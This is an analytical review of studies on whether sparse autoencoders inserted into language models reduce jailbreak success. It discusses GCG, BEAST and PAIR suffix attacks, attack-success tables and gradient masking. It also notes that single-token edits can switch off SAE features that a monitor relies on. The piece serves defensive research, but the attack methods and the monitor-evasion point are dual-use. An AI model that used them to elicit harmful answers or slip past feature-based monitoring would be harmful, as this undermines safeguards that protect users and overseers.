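Inserting a sparse autoencoder into a language model can reduce how often attackers get harmful answers from it, but published tests don't establish that sparsity is the reason. On some models, the attack through the added layer elicited fewer harmful answers than no attack, and part of the apparent protection may come from damage to the model's answers.

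### How a sparse autoencoder differs from an LCA

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Researchers built sparse autoencoders to make these numbers easier to interpret. An autoencoder rewrites an activation h from the residual stream in two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

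ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder computes a list of strengths z, most of them zero. The decoder adds up learned directions, called features, each weighted by its strength. Features play the same role as atoms in sparse coding, and people can often name what a feature responds to. For example, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) worked with features for San Francisco and Covid-19 in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*.

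An LCA solves a new minimization problem for each input. An autoencoder's encoder computes the code in a single forward pass, which is faster but less precise, as *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains. The encoder has its own weights, so training can build in a fixed reduction for features that often overlap. In an LCA, by contrast, a unit inhibits competing units only while it is active.

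Two common variants replace the ReLU. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold and leaves values above it unchanged. TopK keeps the k highest values, so its features compete by rank, as in a k-WTA layer, rather than by explaining away each other's input.

### Attacks on six models with an autoencoder inside

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted one pretrained sparse autoencoder into each of six language models without changing the models' weights. Later layers received the autoencoder's reconstruction ĥ instead of the original activation h. The models have between 2 and 70 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier.

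The study, published in April 2026, concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. The attacker appends a suffix of at most 20 tokens to the request, and this length limit takes the place of ε. The white-box attacks were GCG, which used gradients passed through the autoencoder, and BEAST, which searches without gradients.

The table shows how often GCG succeeded, in percent, on about 218 harmful requests per model. "Protected" means with the autoencoder.

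| Model and layer | Unprotected, no suffix | Unprotected, GCG | Protected, no suffix | Protected, GCG suffix from unprotected model | Protected, GCG through the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 12 | 13.8 | 53.2 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 23.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 19 | 29.6 | 77.3 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 38.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B, layer 34 | 52.8 | 74.8 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | 18.8 | 49.5 | 26.1 | 22.5 | 14.2 |
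| Llama 3.3 70B, layer 50 | 21.6 | 43.1 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B, layer 16 | 48.6 | 53.2 | 16.1 | 9.6 | 16.1 |

Saiyed and colleagues report that the median success rate of GCG fell from 55.0% to 19.1% when the attacker optimized against the model under test. The medians calculated from the per-model figures are 53.2% and 20.0%.

### Did the attack find the suffixes that work?

On both Llama models, GCG suffixes computed through the autoencoder succeeded less often than requests with no suffix. On Mistral, the suffixes made no difference. An attacker can always leave the suffix off, so the low success rates on Llama are evidence that the attack failed, not that the models are robust. Suffixes computed on the unprotected Llama models also succeeded more often than those computed through the autoencoder, which is a sign of gradient masking.

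If the attacker picks the best of the three options for each protected model, the median success rate is 25.0%. That is still less than half the 53.2% for unprotected models, so the failed attacks account for only part of the reported gain. A better attack might reduce the gain further.

Saiyed and colleagues argue that gradient masking isn't the cause because gradients pass through the autoencoder, but those gradients may still mislead the attack. The paper's equations describe a ReLU, but according to Chen and colleagues, the Gemma autoencoders use JumpReLU, whose output jumps at each threshold. In one configuration for Gemma-2 9B, an average of 68 of about 16,000 features are active per token. The gradient then passes through only about 68 directions of a 3,584-dimensional activation and contains no information about features just below their thresholds. GCG partly compensates by measuring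 the actual effect of candidate changes.

With the autoencoder, the attack's final loss on Llama 8B was 31% higher, and the average cosine similarity between successive gradients rose from 0.50 to 0.80. Both measures also rose on Gemma 9B. Saiyed and colleagues interpret this as a bottleneck that confines the attack to fewer directions. However, their measure of the number of directions fell by only 9% on Llama and did not change significantly on Gemma. A higher final loss could mean that good suffixes are rarer, or that the search is worse at finding them.

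A longer attack could help separate these explanations. Saiyed and colleagues ran GCG for 1,500 steps instead of 500 on 50 requests, but they report only how well the resulting suffixes transferred, not how well the suffixes computed on the protected model worked against that model. Suffixes from the unprotected models worked no better on the protected ones after the extra steps. Suffixes computed through Llama's autoencoder went from 24% to 64% success on the unprotected model, so the search was far from finished at 500 steps.

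The median success rate of BEAST, an attack that needs no gradients, fell from 19.4% to 9.7% with the autoencoder. This drop doesn't show that the protected models are robust, because BEAST did worse than the bare request on four of the six unprotected models. On unprotected Gemma 9B, for instance, it succeeded 16.2% of the time, compared with 29.6% without a suffix.

### Sparser codes and earlier layers

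Saiyed and colleagues put five autoencoders of different sparsity into layer 20 of Gemma 9B and tested adversarial suffixes computed on the unprotected model.

| Average number of active features | Success on the protected model |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9% |
| 36 | 3.2% |
| 68 | 14.4% |
| 138 | 15.6% |
| 310 | 21.2% |

On Llama 8B, the attack success rate rose from 0.5% with 32 active features to 2.3% with 256. These tests cover only attackers who ignore the autoencoder. A sparser code discards more of the activation, so it should disrupt a suffix tuned to the original activations, just as JPEG compression disrupted image perturbations.

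The same limitation applies to most of the results on depth. In Gemma 9B, the attack success rate was 0.9% with the autoencoder at layer 5 and 51.4% with it at layer 35. In a seventh model, Qwen2.5 7B, the rate was zero at layer 7 and 59.6% at layer 23, about the same as without an autoencoder. Saiyed and colleagues also ran GCG through the autoencoder at Qwen's layer 19, which raised the rate from 32.4% to 38.2%.

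Attack success also depends on the choice of autoencoder. At layer 19, suffixes from the unprotected Llama 8B succeeded 22.5% of the time with one autoencoder and 0.5% of the time with another.

Autoencoders also reduced the transfer of attacks between different models. GCG suffixes had a median success rate of 8.75% when transferred between unprotected models and 2.65% between protected ones. But the median for unprotected models with no suffix was 25.6%, so most transferred suffixes lowered the attacker's success rate even without autoencoders.

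### What could explain the remaining effect?

The autoencoder changes what the model computes. Without an adversarial suffix, it lowered the rate of harmful answers on five of the six models. Poor gradients can't explain that drop, because there was no attack. But on Llama 8B the rate rose from 18.8% to 26.1%. On Gemma 9B it fell to 1.8%, but GCG raised it to 38.1%.

What remains unclear is whether this change depends on sparsity and whether it leaves the model useful. Different controls would test the possible explanations:

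| Possible explanation | Control | What Saiyed and colleagues did |
|---|---|---|
| Any loss of information has this effect | A dense bottleneck, or random error, with the same reconstruction error | No such control |
| The attack misses suffixes that work | Longer attacks through the autoencoder, starting from suffixes that already work | 1,500 steps, with only transfer results |
| The model gives worse answers to everything | Ordinary benchmarks, and separate counts of refusals and useless answers | No general benchmark |

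A dense bottleneck could serve as a control if it kept the directions in which activations vary most and dropped enough of the others to match the autoencoder's reconstruction error. If it stopped as many attacks as the autoencoder, sparsity would not explain the protection. Random error is easier to add, but it is harder to make comparable to the autoencoder's error. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that autoencoder errors no longer looked unusually disruptive when compared with a better baseline for random changes. A poorly chosen random control could therefore make a sparse layer's effects look unusual.

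Saiyed and colleagues use "clean performance" to mean the rate of harmful answers without a suffix, which doesn't measure the loss of performance for ordinary users. Chen and colleagues did measure this loss, with autoencoders from the same Gemma collection. Inserting one autoencoder reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 49.3% to 44.2% for the 2B model, from 70.0% to 64.2% for the 9B model and from 72.1% to 70.9% for the 27B model. Fine-tuning the models to work with their autoencoders recovered some of the loss. Adding more autoencoders quickly becomes impractical. Llama 8B with five autoencoders predicted text worse than a method that uses only each token's overall frequency.

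A model that writes worse answers may also write fewer usable harmful ones. Saiyed and colleagues' black-box tests, which used 1,500 existing jailbreak prompts, hint at this. One classifier judged 23.2% of answers harmful without the autoencoder and 16.0% with it, but the share of answers without a stock refusal phrase stayed about the same, at 96.0% and 96.9%. The models apparently didn't refuse more often, so their answers may have become less useful to an attacker. The evidence is weak because the classifier's confidence intervals overlap and a search for stock phrases can miss refusals.

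### Using sparse features without a bottleneck

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, use an autoencoder in a way that loses no information. They compare a harmful request on its own with the same request inside a jailbreak prompt, and select features whose strengths differ consistently. During use, they shift those features back towards their values for the plain request, decode the result and add back the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The encoder's output then cancels, which leaves

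h̃ = h + α W_dec (m ⊙ Δ)

Δ is the average difference in feature strengths, m selects the features to shift and α sets the size of the shift. The defense only adds one fixed vector to the residual stream. It has no thresholds, so it can't mask gradients as a JumpReLU layer can, and any protection must come from a change in what the model computes.

Assogba and colleagues also compared the sparse method with a dense one, which computes its vector directly from the activations. On all four models they tested, the sparse method gave more safety for the same loss of ability. Its main drawback was poorer instruction following. The comparison is evidence that sparse features help to choose a good direction, but not that passing activations through a sparse code protects a model. The strongest attack was PAIR, a black-box method in which another language model rewrites the prompt in response to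 the target's answers. A white-box attacker could easily include the fixed vector in the gradient calculation.

### Features that disappear when the wording changes

Small changes to a prompt can replace many of the active features. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) attacked sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2 and Llama 3 by changing a single token, which reduced the overlap between the original and new sets of strongest features to roughly 20 to 30%. When they targeted particular active features, they could switch off about 90% of them. Their paper, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, was first released as *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*.

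The models' own activations seemed much more stable. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on them to detect a broad property of the text, such as whether a request was harmful. The attack raised the classifiers' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points. The classifiers tested only one broad property per dataset, and changing a word can legitimately change other features. But even replacing a word with a synonym reduced the overlap by about 30%.

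This doesn't directly contradict Saiyed and colleagues, because later layers of a protected model receive the reconstruction, not the list of active features. If a change in wording swaps one feature for a similar one, the list changes but the reconstruction may stay almost the same. The fragility is a more immediate problem for anyone who monitors a model through its features, because an attacker could switch off the feature that signals a harmful request.

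Features are also unreliable without an attacker. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, generated texts similar to those that activate a feature and found that many interpretable features often failed to activate on them. Features in wider autoencoders were less reliable on average. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, added adjectives to nouns, as in "yellow shovel", and found that some of the noun's features became inactive. TopK keeps a fixed number of features active, so when the adjective activates new features, some of the noun's features must become inactive.

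In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to TopK's cutoff. They measured how often features that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. Rare features in GPT-2 did so 64.5% of the time on average with k = 32, but only 49.7% with k = 128, while the autoencoder's width made little difference. Active features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it. In more than half of the examples at k = 128, the weakest feature kept was less than 0.01 above the strongest one cut, the same kind of crowding as in a k-WTA layer.

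A larger k improved reconstruction but made rare features less stable. Huang and colleagues recovered some stability by training the autoencoder to keep a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors in paraphrases of that text. This raised the stability figure for rare features by 8.8 percentage points with little effect on reconstruction.

Replacing the one-pass encoder with an iterative one might also help, since it would restore some of the competition in an LCA. The evidence so far is mixed, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). In controlled experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, a more exact solver still failed to recover the right features from an autoencoder's existing dictionary, which suggests that the problem was the dictionary. But Sun and colleagues found that iterative encoding made features more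 selective in a small language model. These evaluations measured the quality of the features, not resistance to jailbreaks.
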